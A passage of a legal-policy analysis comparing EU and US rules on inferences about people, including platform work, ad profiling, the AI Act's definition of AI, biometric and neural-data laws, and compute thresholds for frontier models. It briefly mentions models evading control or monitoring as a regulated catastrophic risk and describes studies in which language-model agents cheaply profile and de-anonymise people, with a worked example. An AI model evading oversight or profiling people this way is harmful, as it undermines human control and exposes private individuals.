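The EU's Platform Work Directive, adopted in 2024, has a longer list of forbidden inferences. It concerns people who find work through apps such as Uber and Deliveroo, about 43 million in the EU. Under Article 7, platforms may not use automated monitoring or decision-making systems to process personal data in order to infer:

- racial or ethnic origin, or migration status
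- political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs, or trade union membership
- disability, state of health, or emotional or psychological state
- sex life or sexual orientation.

Article 7 also forbids platforms from predicting whether workers will exercise fundamental rights, for example by joining a union or taking collective action. A platform can breach this ban even if it makes no decision about the worker. The ban covers predictions from any personal data, including messages, ratings, location and faces. Workers cannot waive it by consenting, and it protects both employees and the self-employed from the start of recruitment.

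The main limit of Article 7 is that it covers only platforms. A delivery platform that inferred its couriers' moods from their messages would breach it, but a supermarket that did the same to its own drivers would not. "Emotional or psychological state" also suggests a condition at a particular time, so a platform could argue that the stability score is outside the ban because emotional stability is a lasting trait. That argument would fail if the score amounted to a conclusion about the worker's mental health.

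A rule about inference can also miss harm that involves no inference. In 2020 a court in Bologna ruled that Deliveroo's system had unlawfully penalised couriers. The system reduced couriers' access to shifts after they missed work, even when they had been ill or on strike (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026, *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*). It did not need to infer who was ill or who supported the strike, because strikers would lose shifts even if it treated every absence alike.

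Member states had until 2 December 2026 to incorporate the directive into national law. Only four met the deadline, according to Stawiska (2026), in *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery*. Haász (2026), in *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét*, lists them as Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia. Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia had implemented parts of the directive, and about ten other countries had finished consultations or published plans. The day before the deadline, Simet and Bacciarelli counted eight countries, including Germany and Denmark, that had not published a draft.

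A directive binds governments, so a worker generally cannot enforce it against a private company until it becomes national law. Because of the delay, a courier in Germany cannot yet rely on Article 7 against a platform, although the GDPR already applies. In the meantime, regulators can act under existing law. In August 2026, the Dutch authorities fined Uber €825 million for dismissing drivers through automated systems. The Court of Justice can also fine governments that implement a directive late.

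### Advertising based on sensitive profiles

The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online intermediaries, restricts one use of sensitive inferences. Under Article 26(3), online platforms may not show ads based on profiling that uses special categories of data. Explicit consent does not lift the ban, although it can lift the GDPR's Article 9 ban on processing such data. The DSA ban has applied generally since February 2024, with an exemption for small companies, and fines can reach 6% of a platform's worldwide annual turnover. A separate rule forbids ads based on any profiling if the platform is reasonably certain that the user is a minor.

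The ban does not mention inferences, but *OT* and *Meta* suggest that it covers them. A platform uses data concerning health if it deduces from someone's browsing that she is pregnant and therefore shows her advertisements for prams, but it does not profile anyone if it shows the same advertisement to everyone who opens an article about prams. Group membership is a less obvious case. In 2024 LinkedIn stopped letting advertisers target users in the EU by their LinkedIn groups, after campaign groups complained that membership could reveal sensitive characteristics and the Commission asked the company for information.

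The ban covers only advertisements, and only on services that store users' content and make it public, such as social networks and marketplaces. It does not normally cover a newspaper that profiles readers of its own website. A social network may still use a profile to choose which posts a user sees, subject to the GDPR. Nannini notes that the DSA treats this practice more lightly, requiring platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU to offer at least one version of each recommender system that does not rely on profiling.

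### State rules in the United States

Regulations by California's privacy agency, in effect since January 2026, require larger businesses to carry out a risk assessment before certain kinds of processing, including some that infer people's traits. They do not ban these inferences. A business must do an assessment before it uses automated processing to infer traits such as intelligence, aptitude, performance at work, health, reliability or predispositions from "systematic observation" of a job applicant, worker, student or applicant to an educational programme. Systematic observation means methodical and regular or continuous monitoring, for example by video, audio recording or location tracking. A business must also do an assessment before it infers such traits from a person's presence at a sensitive location, such as a clinic, a union office or a place of worship.

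In the assessment, the business must describe the processing and weigh its benefits against the risks to people's privacy. Businesses have until the end of 2027 to complete the assessment for activities that began before 2026 and continue.

These triggers can apply even if no one makes a decision based on the inference. For example, a warehouse that uses cameras to predict which workers will become less productive must assess the risks. But an employer that uses system (c) to infer emotional stability from one cover letter does not trigger this duty by that inference alone, because it has not observed the applicant systematically.

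California's rules on automated decisions could still apply to that employer. They cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making in significant decisions, including those about jobs, loans, housing, education and healthcare. From January 2027, businesses must tell people about such technology in advance, explain on request how it was used and, subject to exceptions, let them opt out. The rules do not apply if a recruiter understands the score, considers it alongside other relevant information and has the authority to reach a different result.

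Colorado regulates inferences and decisions in separate laws. Its privacy rules cover sensitive inferences about a person's racial or ethnic origin, religious beliefs, health condition, sex life, sexual orientation or citizenship. Without consent, a business may process these inferences only for a purpose that would be obvious to a reasonable consumer, must delete them within 24 hours and may not share them. The rules do not limit the source of the data or the decision that follows. But the state's privacy act does not protect people acting as employees or job applicants, so it does not cover an inference about an applicant's religion.

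Both versions of Colorado's AI law apply according to how AI is used, so they don't cover an inference that plays no part in a decision. The original act, passed in 2024, required reasonable care to prevent discrimination by AI that was a substantial factor in important decisions, such as hiring and lending. Legislators postponed its start from February to June 2026, then replaced it in May 2026 with a narrower law, SB 26-189, which is due to apply from January 2027. The new law centres on notice, explanations of unfavourable decisions, correction of data and human review.

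California's SB 7, the No Robo Bosses Act, would have barred employers from using automated decision systems to infer a worker's protected status, such as religion or disability. The bill did not limit this ban to biometric data or to particular decisions. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in October 2025, objecting to overly broad restrictions and notice requirements, and the bill's author introduced a revised version, SB 947, in 2026. A narrower Illinois law, which took effect in January 2026, bars employers from using AI that has a discriminatory effect in decisions such as hiring, and from using postcodes as a proxy for protected groups.

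### What the rules add to the inference

Nearly all of these rules depend on what is inferred about a person and also on where the data came from, where the inference takes place or what happens next.

| Rule | Conclusion or prediction | Added condition | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, social scoring | Evaluation from social behaviour or personal characteristics | Worse treatment in an unrelated context, or unjustified or disproportionate treatment | Ban |
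| AI Act, crime prediction | Risk of committing an offence | Profiling or personality traits are the only basis | Ban |
| AI Act, biometric categorisation | Race, beliefs, union membership, sex life or sexual orientation | Biometric data | Ban |
| AI Act, Article 6(3) | Any evaluation that counts as profiling | A use listed in Annex III | High-risk duties from December 2027 |
| Platform Work Directive, Article 7 | Listed sensitive attributes and the exercise of rights | Work through a digital platform | Ban, once in national law |
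| DSA, Article 26(3) | Profiles that use sensitive data | Advertising on an online platform | Ban |
| California, risk assessments | Traits such as aptitude, health and reliability | Systematic observation of workers, students or applicants, or presence at a sensitive location | Risk assessment |
| Colorado, privacy rules | Listed sensitive attributes | The person is not acting as a worker or job applicant | Consent, or strict limits and deletion within 24 hours |

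Each kind of condition leaves a different gap. If a rule depends on the source of the data, a company can reach the same conclusion from other data. If it depends on the setting, the same practice remains lawful elsewhere, as with the supermarket's drivers. Rules about decisions tend to bind whoever makes the decision. Langenbucher's *Financial Profiling* finds that existing lending law mostly targets the bank that uses a profile, although the company that produced the profile often determines the result. It credits the AI Act with also regulating the companies that develop profiling systems.

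For the employer assessing applicants' emotional stability, the conditions matter more than the inference itself. None of the bans in the table would normally stop an employer outside the platform economy from asking system (c) to infer emotional stability from a cover letter. In the EU, the AI Act will impose duties on that practice from December 2027, because the employer is using the system to recruit.

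## What happens when a rule names the technique or the data source?

A regulator may struggle to prove that a company inferred an applicant's state of mind, but it is usually easier to find out whether the company scanned faces, recorded brain signals or used machine learning. Some rules use one of these facts as the trigger, including the AI Act's definition of AI, biometric privacy laws and recent laws on neural data.

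### How the AI Act lost its list of techniques

The Commission's 2021 proposal defined an AI system as software developed with "one or more of the techniques and approaches listed in Annex I" that could generate outputs such as predictions. *Artificial Intelligence Act (Articles 1-29, Annexes I-IV)* (2021), a collection of comments by Hungary, Ireland and France, reproduces this wording. The annex had three entries: machine learning, logic- and knowledge-based approaches, and "statistical approaches, Bayesian estimation, search and optimization methods".

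System (b), the regression on questionnaire answers, clearly fell under the last entry. So did a spreadsheet that predicts next year's sales by fitting a trend line to past sales, though few people would call that AI.

National governments wanted a narrower definition. In November 2021 Slovenia, which was chairing their negotiations, circulated a compromise text, the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation laying down harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2021). It kept the list but added that a system must work out how to achieve its objectives by "learning, reasoning or modelling", partly to exclude traditional software. Several governments still found a later version "too broad and ambiguous", according to Agence Europe's *Czech Presidency of EU Council wants to review European Commission's powers*. The governments' agreed position, the Council's *Proposal for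 a Regulation laying down harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2022), limited the definition to machine learning and to logic- and knowledge-based approaches. It dropped the statistical entry and deleted the annex, along with the Commission's power to update it.

The final Act's definition of an AI system names no technique. It describes a machine-based system that operates with some autonomy, may adapt after deployment, and infers from its input how to generate outputs "that can influence physical or virtual environments". The Act defines AI this way to stay close to the definitions that international organisations use and to leave room for new technology, according to its preamble, reproduced on the European Commission's *Recital 12* page.

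Most of these conditions exclude very little. In its 2025 guidelines, the European Commission treats the ability to adapt as optional and considers a system autonomous enough if the system can produce an output that no human has exactly specified. Whether software is AI therefore depends mostly on the word "infers", which the preamble explains by naming the two groups of techniques that remained after the negotiations. Technique therefore still largely determines what the definition covers, even though the definition no longer contains the list.

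### A regression that scores people

The Commission's guidelines exclude several kinds of simple software from the definition. These include basic data processing (such as filtering a customer database), classical heuristics (such as a chess program that looks ahead and evaluates positions by fixed rules), and simple prediction (such as forecasting tomorrow's temperature from last week's average).

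System (b) depends on a further exclusion, for "systems for improving mathematical optimisation", because the Commission mentions linear and logistic regression there. System (b) is a linear regression, since its score is a weighted sum. A logistic regression turns such a sum into a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w₀ + w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ))

Lenders have used this formula for decades to estimate whether a borrower will repay. The Commission accepts that such models can infer, but says they do not go beyond "basic data processing". It treats many years of established use as one sign of that.

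The guidelines are ambiguous about what this excludes. They refer to systems that "accelerate and approximate" established methods "such as linear or logistic regression". This could exclude regressions themselves, which is how Bertuzzi reported it in *AI developers, users see guidelines on EU's definition of AI system* (2025). The legal blog Data Protection Report expected companies to welcome the exclusion but saw no obvious logic behind the guidelines' examples (*The Commission's guidelines on AI systems*, 2025).

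Alternatively, the wording could exclude only software that speeds up some other calculation. One of the Commission's examples is a weather model that uses machine learning to approximate the physics of clouds. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL) takes this view in *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity*, arguing that logistic regression remains within the Act when an authority uses it to decide, for example, who is eligible for public assistance. The Commission distinguishes adjustments that make a program run faster from adjustments to its "decision making models", and ICCL puts these uses of logistic regression in the second group.

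ICCL's interpretation fits system (b) better. The statistician derived the weights from data on past employees whose stability was already known, which matches the Commission's description of supervised learning. The questionnaire also does not speed up any other calculation. But a supplier who disagrees can cite the Commission's own words, and because the guidelines are not binding, the question will stay open until the Court of Justice decides a case.

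If the regression is not an AI system, none of the Act's rules on AI systems apply to it, including the social-scoring ban and the duties for recruitment tools. The clause that keeps profiling systems high-risk doesn't apply either, because it covers only AI systems. The same problem affects credit scoring, which the European Commission gives as an example of a high-risk use. The GDPR would apply to any bank that scores borrowers this way, but a bank with an old logistic regression might have no duties under the Act, while a bank whose neural network rejected the same borrowers would have to comply with it.

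Even on ICCL's interpretation, the definition depends on where the weights came from. If a personnel manager relying on intuition happened to choose the same weights as the statistician, their two programs would give every applicant the same score. But only the statistician's could be an AI system, because the manager's just executes a rule written by a person.

One reason to treat the two programs differently is that software that derives weights from past data can absorb old prejudices without anyone noticing, while someone chose each of the manager's weights and can be asked to defend it. A fitted regression carries the same risk as other software that learns from past data, so this reasoning does not support excluding it.

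The definition is easier to apply to newer systems. The Commission's examples of machine learning include image classifiers and language models that learn to predict the next word, so systems (a) and (c) qualify. System (d) also qualifies because it runs on such a model.

### Scans of the face in Illinois

The Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 has one of the best-known source-based triggers. It protects "biometric identifiers", which it defines as a retina or iris scan, a fingerprint, a voiceprint, or a scan of hand or face geometry. A scan of face geometry typically measures the relative positions of features such as the eyes, nose and mouth. The definition expressly excludes photographs, writing samples and physical descriptions.

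Before a private company collects a biometric identifier, it must tell the person in writing what it is collecting, why and for how long, and get a written release. People can sue for $1,000 for a negligent violation or $5,000 for an intentional or reckless one. In *Rosenbach v. Six Flags* (2019), a mother sued a theme park that had taken her son's thumbprint for a season pass. The Illinois Supreme Court held that she did not need to show any harm beyond the violation. Facebook later paid $650 million to settle a case about software that suggested names for faces in photographs. In 2024 legislators reduced potential damages by limiting each person to one recovery, however many times a company had scanned them.

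The law treats the employer's four systems differently depending on their input. System (a) may need a written release from every applicant because it analyses faces on video, whether it infers emotional stability, age or nothing from them. System (c) needs no release because it analyses a cover letter, even though it reaches the same conclusion as system (a).

Even system (a) could fall outside the Illinois law. In *Zellmer v. Meta* (2024), a federal appeals court held that the numerical "face signatures" Facebook had created for people without accounts were not biometric identifiers because they could not identify anyone. A company that tracks an applicant's eyebrows and mouth only to classify expressions could make the same argument, although Illinois courts are not obliged to accept it. The legislature wrote the law with identification in mind, so it does not fit well with software that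 analyses a face without recognising it.

### Emotions in faces and in words

The AI Act's ban on inferring emotions at work and in education similarly covers only inferences from biometric data. Yet Article 5(1)(f), which contains the ban, refers to AI systems that "infer emotions of a natural person" and does not mention biometric data. Wolters Kluwer's *The Prohibition of AI Emotion Recognition Technologies in the Workplace* notes that legislators added the ban after the 2021 proposal.

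The limit comes from Article 3(39), which defines an "emotion recognition system" as one that identifies or infers emotions or intentions from biometric data. The ban does not use that term, but other parts of the Act do. The February 2025 version of *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* concludes that the ban should have a similar scope "for consistency reasons". According to Horiuchi, the final version of July 2025 also excludes written text from the ban.

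Within that limit, the Commission interprets the ban broadly. Describing anger as an "angry attitude" does not avoid the ban. The ban protects job applicants as well as employees, and its medical exception does not allow an employer to monitor staff for burnout. Biometric data include typing rhythm, heartbeat and electroencephalography (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity through sensors on the scalp. The data do not have to be able to identify the person, so the argument that succeeded in *Zellmer* would not work here.

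Under the Commission's guidelines, any system that infers emotions "not on the basis of biometric data" falls outside the ban. Their example is a system that infers emotions from written text "to define the style or the tone of a certain article", but the exclusion would also cover one that searches employees' emails for signs of anger. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* likewise concludes that inferring emotions from written text is outside the ban.

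Suppose a call-centre worker is replying to a rude customer in a chat window. The employer breaches the ban if its software infers from the worker's typing rhythm that they are angry, but not if it infers this from the words they type. On a telephone call, the employer may not analyse the worker's tone of voice for anger, but it could argue that it may transcribe the call and analyse the transcript.

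The Act's preamble gives the Commission's interpretation some support. It refers specifically to biometric data when it warns that inferring emotions may lead to discrimination and intrude on people's rights. It also says that people express emotions differently across cultures and situations, which is a familiar objection to reading emotions from faces. But the legislators did not use the Act's defined term in the ban, and their concern about the imbalance of power at work applies just as much to an employer who infers emotions from messages. The Court of Justice could still decide that the ban covers text.

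System (a) breaches the ban if its categories are emotions, such as fear or anger, even though the employer only wants a stability score. If the categories are only movements, such as a frown, the supplier could argue that the system infers a lasting trait rather than an emotion. The guidelines do not settle this, and the Future of Privacy Forum notes that they do not distinguish emotions from moods. System (c) is outside the ban whether it looks for fear or stability, because it reads only text.

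Outside workplaces and schools, emotion recognition systems are high-risk, and the organisations that use them must tell people about them. The Act's definition of these systems covers only inferences from biometric data, so neither rule applies to a shop's chatbot merely because it infers from a customer's messages that they are upset.

### Neural data

Laws on neural data have followed the spread of devices that record nervous system activity, from implants to consumer headbands. Chile acted first, amending its constitution in 2021. Horiuchi explains that the amendment directs legislators to protect brain activity, and information from it, when they regulate the use of science and technology on people.

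California's SB 1223, passed in 2024, added neural data to the types of "sensitive personal information" covered by the state's consumer privacy law. The definition of neural data excludes inferences from non-neural sources, so a conclusion drawn from someone's emails is not sensitive merely because it concerns the person's mind. It can still be personal information under the law's general rule on inferences.

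People in California can limit what a business does with their sensitive information only if the business collects or processes it to infer characteristics about them. The right therefore depends on both the source of the data and its use for inference. A company that uses brain signals only to move a cursor could fall outside the rule, but one that uses the same signals to judge a person's mood would not.

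Colorado's HB24-1058, also from 2024, protects neural data as a type of "biological data". Its definition covers measurements of the central or peripheral nervous system that a device can process. But Horiuchi points out that biological data count only if someone uses them, or intends to use them, for identification. A headband that estimates its wearer's stress without identifying anyone by their brain signals may therefore be outside the law, even though it collects neural data.

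UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, took a much broader approach in its Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology, which its member states adopted in November 2025. Horiuchi highlights three parts of it:

- Paragraph 17 asks for consistent ethical principles for neural, indirect neural and non-neural data that allow inferences about mental states.
- Paragraph 83 recommends regulation in tiers according to risk.
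- Paragraphs 85 and 86 ask governments to consider all these data sensitive. They also address companies that make access to goods or services depend on handing over such data, share the data without a proper legal basis or explicit opt-in, or use them for targeted advertising without consent.

The Recommendation is not binding, and it does not specify who would owe which duties. Its scope is also hard to limit, because almost any letter allows some inference about its writer's state of mind. A government that took paragraph 85 literally might have to treat most private correspondence as sensitive data.

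### The same score from two sources

Horiuchi's matched case, introduced at the start, compares two identical instability scores, one from neural signals and one from the applicant's writing. Only the data source differs, so any difference in legal treatment must be due to that source.

| Rule | Score from neural signals | Score from writing |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR | Personal data and profiling | Personal data and profiling |
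| AI Act, recruitment | High-risk from December 2027 if the system is AI | The same |
| AI Act, emotion ban | Banned if the system infers emotions from the signals | Outside, on the Commission's interpretation |
| Illinois biometric law | Outside, because the list omits brain signals | Outside |
| California neural data | The signals are sensitive, but the score may not be | Not covered |
| Colorado neural data | Outside, because the privacy act leaves out job applicants | Outside |
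| Chile's constitution | Special protection | No special protection |
| UNESCO Recommendation | Within its scope, but not binding | Within its scope, but not binding |

An employer in California could avoid the extra protection for neural data by replacing the headband with a language model. The applicant would gain nothing from the change, because the same person would make the same decision from the same score. Horiuchi presents such avoidance as a possibility that the rules create, and cites no evidence that employers have done it. Horiuchi does cite evidence that other data can support inferences about the mind. Balliu and colleagues used data that smartphones had collected in the background to predict how the severity of individual people's depression would change.

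The comparison does not depend on either score being correct. Horiuchi draws on work by Barrett and colleagues, who found weaknesses in inferring emotions from faces, and by Poldrack, who found weaknesses in inferring mental processes from brain scans. Activity in one brain region can accompany several mental processes, so it does not prove that any particular one occurred. A law that singles out neural data could give the false impression that a score from a headband reads the mind more directly than one based on an essay.

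### The case for naming the source

Despite this gap, source-based triggers have the advantage that an inspector can check them without finding out what a model concluded from the data. The inspector can look for cameras and headbands, read the supplier contract and check which files a company stores. This makes such rules practicable in Schuett's sense, at least when the definition is clear. The difficulty with regression suggests that technique is a less reliable guide, because an inspector could know exactly how system (b) works and still not know whether it counts as AI.

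A rule about sources can also apply before any harm occurs. Under the Illinois law, people learn about a scan and can refuse it before the company collects any data. But someone whose employer analyses their old emails may never find out about the analysis. Early protection matters for data that people cannot replace, such as the shape of their face. It also guards against future inferences, since a company that keeps brain recordings may later be able to extract information from them that nobody can extract today.

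Some data sources are invasive in themselves. An implant requires surgery, and its wearer may be unable to remove it or switch it off. A closed-loop device records signals and intervenes in response, for example by stimulating the brain, so it can affect a person even if nobody else sees a conclusion about them. Horiuchi accepts these points and adds that limiting mental privacy to neural data keeps it from covering every impression one person forms of another.

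### Source as an aggravating factor

Horiuchi proposes a compromise in which the data source affects how strict the duties are, but not whether the law applies. The law would apply if someone treats the output as evidence about a person's mind, so it would cover both versions of the instability score. A series of questions would then determine which of three tiers of duties applies to each permitted practice.

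Both scores would fall into the highest tier because the employer uses them to make a major decision. The employer would have to validate each score for that use, tell applicants how it affects the decision, and give a human reviewer the authority to override it. An ordinary headband would not trigger further duties merely because it collects neural data.

Horiuchi then changes the neural version in three ways, one at a time. If the device is invasive, its use must be necessary, with safeguards for bodily safety and device removal. If it is closely integrated with the person's body, the person must be able to control it and stop using it safely. If it can perform closed-loop intervention, it needs an emergency stop and independent safety testing. The scores stay in the same tier because their use in hiring already puts them in the highest one.

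The data source would also change the tier when less is at stake. An app that estimates its user's mood from a diary stored on their phone would normally be in the lowest tier, while one that did so through an implant would be at least in the middle tier. Horiuchi would presumptively prohibit closed-loop interventions made without consent if they could materially override or redirect a person's actions or decisions. Horiuchi proposes these tiers but acknowledges that no evidence yet shows where the thresholds should be.

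The compromise would remove the advantage of switching from a headband to a language model, while keeping extra protection against implants and closed-loop devices. But it would lose some of the ease of checking that makes source-based triggers attractive. An inspector could still tell whether a device is invasive by examining it, but showing that the law applies would require evidence that someone treated the output as evidence about the applicant's mind. The employer's prompt asking for a rating of emotional stability would show this for system (c), but system (d) has no such prompt.

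## Do compute and capability thresholds reach inferences about people?

The agent in system (d) runs on a general-purpose model that another company trained. Lawmakers have written separate rules for companies that train such models, and whether these rules apply depends on how capable the model is or how much computation went into training it. The rules apply in the same way whether an applicant's data came from a headband or a cover letter. But they bind few companies, and lawmakers wrote them mostly with other harms in mind.

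### How the thresholds work

The AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation, and it adds stricter duties if a model poses "systemic risk". Under Article 51, a model belongs in that class if it has high-impact capabilities, the Act's term for those of the most advanced models. There are three ways to establish this:

- Evaluators can measure the model's capabilities with benchmarks and other technical tools.
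- The European Commission can designate a model whose capabilities or impact are equivalent, considering factors such as its size, the tools it can use and how many users it has.
- The Act presumes high-impact capabilities if training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic such as one multiplication.

A common estimate of training compute is six operations per weight for each token (a word or fragment of a word) in the training text. A model with 70 billion weights trained on 15 trillion tokens would need about 6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 6.3 × 10^24 operations, just below the Act's threshold. The developer of a model above the threshold must notify the Commission, but may argue that the model exceptionally poses no systemic risk. Unless that argument succeeds, the developer must evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report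 serious incidents and keep the model secure. The Act still regulates these models by capability after the 2026 amendments, according to the European Parliament's timeline, and the duties have applied since August 2025.

American states chose a higher figure. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, covers "frontier models", which Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) describes as general, adaptable models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The count includes later fine-tuning and other material modifications. All developers must publish a transparency report when they release such a model, and those with annual revenue above $500 million have further duties. New York's amended RAISE Act uses the same figure and takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to IRMI. Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law, according to the American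 Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

In the EU, a model below the compute threshold can still qualify through the other two routes, but in California it can't, because the threshold is part of the definition. Legislators removed models below the threshold from the bill, according to a California State Assembly analysis. They also replaced the Attorney General's power to adjust which developers the bill covers with yearly recommendations from the state's technology department, so lowering the threshold would require a new law. According to the statute's findings, reproduced in the Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB 53 September 2025*, models behind the frontier may one day pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation.

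### The harms lawmakers had in mind

SB 53 addresses catastrophic risks, which in the July 2025 version meant risks of more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage, according to another California State Assembly analysis. The enacted law refers to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve help with weapons of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human oversight, or a model that evades control. A model that wrongly marked thousands of applicants as unstable would not cause such an incident.

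The EU's concept of systemic risk is wider. It includes foreseeable negative effects on fundamental rights that can spread at scale, and the Act's preamble mentions discrimination and harm to privacy. Profiling by a widely used model could therefore qualify. In practice, most developers look to a voluntary code of practice, because the Commission has not yet requested technical standards for general-purpose models. The code names four risks that every signatory must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Manipulation is the closest to profiling, since personalised persuasion requires some knowledge of its target. Signatories must also consider other risks, including those to fundamental rights, but they have some room to conclude that profiling is not a systemic risk.

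Both sets of rules also leave out the employer. Under New York's law, companies that only use other developers' models or build applications on them are not frontier developers, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains, so the law also leaves out a firm that sells a hiring tool built on someone else's model. In the EU, Commission guidelines generally treat a company that modifies a general-purpose model as its developer only if the modification takes more than a third of the original training compute, and fine-tuning a model to rate cover letters would take far less.

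### What compute says about capability

A compute threshold is practical because developers can estimate a model's training compute before training starts, and an inspector can check the figure against records without testing the model. But the threshold works as a stand-in for capability only if models trained with similar amounts of compute have similar abilities.

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, gave evidence against this in December 2026. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) disclosed that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that had advanced the frontier of what AI can do. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, attributed this to rapid progress in algorithms, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*. The figure includes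 the training that follows a model's initial training on text, according to a clarification by Anthropic's Sam McCandlish reported in *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026). The states' rule on counting later modifications would therefore not push these models over the threshold.

Some of the world's most capable models are thus not "frontier models" under California and New York law. Anthropic may still be a frontier developer because, as someone noted in reply to backslashN, the statement does not rule out that its largest models used more than 10^26 operations. But SB 53 requires transparency reports only for models above the threshold.

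The gap will widen if developers keep reaching the same capability with less computation, a trend that Epoch AI, a research group, tracks as "software efficiency". If, for illustration, the computation needed for a given capability fell to a third of its previous level each year, a capability that takes 10^26 operations today would take 10^26 / 3² ≈ 1.1 × 10^25 after two years. After three years, it would be below the EU's figure as well.

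Anthropic has responded partly by proposing a lower threshold, which since June 2026 has been 10^25 operations for large developers, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected that this could impose costs on smaller developers and favour better-funded ones. He put leading models at roughly 10^27 operations, a hundred times the proposed threshold, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*. Kaplan's disclosure a few days later shows that this estimate is a poor guide to at least one leading developer.

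Kaplan also proposes to combine tests of finished models with measures of how well they can evade monitoring and how much they contribute to developing new AI. Radar Digital notes that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet were almost equally good at predicting text after their initial training, but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities because of what was done to them afterwards. Kaplan's proposal would fix much of what is wrong with compute as a measure of general capability. It would not measure how well a model can profile people, because its aim is to stop AI from improving itself without human oversight.

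### How well models can profile people

Profiling includes at least three tasks: looking up facts about a person, inferring demographic attributes such as age or income, and inferring psychological traits. Models differ greatly in how well they do each.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Profiling for Pennies*, built an agent that typically starts with only a person's full name and affiliation. It searches public sources, filters the results, reconciles conflicting evidence and assembles a profile. The profiles were more than 90% factually accurate, and each took under ten minutes and cost less than $3. The agent also did better than human analysts. One use the researchers anticipate is bulk screening of candidates by headhunting firms, which is close to what the employer does with system (d).

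Such a profile includes inferences as well as looked-up facts. Chen and colleagues distinguish details that a search engine can find, such as an email address, from attributes that a model infers from the context of a single source, and from conclusions that an agent reaches by combining several sources. In one example of the last kind, a student posts a screenshot of an email accepting their first paper at a conference, with the name blacked out. Another post praises the food "near campus", and the platform displays the city. If the city has only one university, the agent can look for that university in the conference's public list of papers and find the student's name, even though no single source links the name to the posts.

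The 90% figure is strong evidence that agents can compile facts cheaply, but it is a limited measure of profiling. The researchers assume that the agent gets its starting details from sites such as Google Scholar, and people listed there probably leave more public traces than most job applicants. The figure also measures factual accuracy, so it doesn't show how accurately an agent can judge someone's temperament.

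The best-known early test of demographic inference is *Beyond Memorization* (2023), by Staab, Vero and colleagues. They had language models guess eight attributes from the comments of 520 Reddit profiles: age, sex, location, place of birth, education, occupation, income and relationship status. The best model, GPT-4, was right about 85% of the time with its first guess and about 95% with three guesses, at roughly a hundredth of the cost of human labour. In an example repeated by Chen and colleagues, a commenter complains about waiting for a "hook turn", mentions the price of "34d" and remembers watching *Twin Peaks* after school. A hook turn is a traffic manoeuvre associated with Melbourne, 34D is a bra size, and the series dates from the early 1990s. A model can infer that the commenter is probably a woman in Melbourne aged 45 to 50.

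The models in that study are now old, so 85% is best read as what was already possible in 2023. It also applies only to attributes that a careful reader could work out, because the answer key came from people who read the profiles with the help of a search engine and the forum names. Many Reddit users reveal less about themselves.

Results for personality are much weaker. The correlation of .29 that Peters and Matz found between models' estimates and people's self-reports is an average, and the figures for individual traits ranged from .22 to .33, according to Horiuchi. To see what .29 means for an employer, suppose that both the estimates and the self-reports follow a normal distribution and that the employer rejects everyone whom the model places in the less stable half. The share of rejected applicants who also belong in the less stable half by their own account is

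1/2 + arcsin(0.29)/π ≈ 0.59.

A coin toss would score 0.50. About four in ten of the rejected applicants would therefore have described themselves as more stable than average. Self-reports are an imperfect standard, but nothing here suggests that the ability to find someone's employer or guess their age brings with it the ability to judge their personality.

### What each threshold would catch

Profiling does not need a large model. Suppose the statistician behind system (b) had answers to 20 questions from 1,000 past employees. Fitting the weights would take roughly 1,000 × 20² = 400,000 operations, less than a billionth of a billionth of the EU's threshold. More computation would hardly improve the score, since there are only 20 answers per person to learn from.

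Such simple methods can reveal sensitive traits. Wang, Taft and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond PII*, note that researchers were predicting private attributes from digital records long before language models made it easier. In 2013 Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel took the Facebook Likes of more than 58,000 volunteers, compressed them into a smaller set of numbers and applied linear and logistic regression. Given one gay man and one heterosexual man, the model could tell which was which 88% of the time. Estimates of openness to experience, a personality trait, correlated at .43 with questionnaire scores, higher than for any trait in Peters and Matz's study. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the regressions were trained on the volunteers' own test results and the language models were not. But a company profiling its customers can often collect that kind of data.

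Small language models can profile people too. The smallest version of Llama 2 that Staab and colleagues tested has 7 billion weights and was trained on 2 trillion tokens. Its training took about 8.4 × 10^22 operations, less than a hundredth of the EU's threshold. It still guessed about half of the attributes correctly, compared with about two thirds for the version with 70 billion weights. Compute therefore has some bearing on how well a model profiles people, but there is no sharp line between models that can do it and models that can't.

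A legislature could instead set a threshold for profiling ability itself. Evaluators would give a model texts by people whose attributes they know and count the correct guesses. The materials already exist. Wang and colleagues used SynthPAI, a set of artificial online comments that covers the same eight attributes and grades each inference from 1 (easy) to 5 (hard). A fair score would have to allow for lucky guesses, for example by using

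(a − c) / (1 − c),

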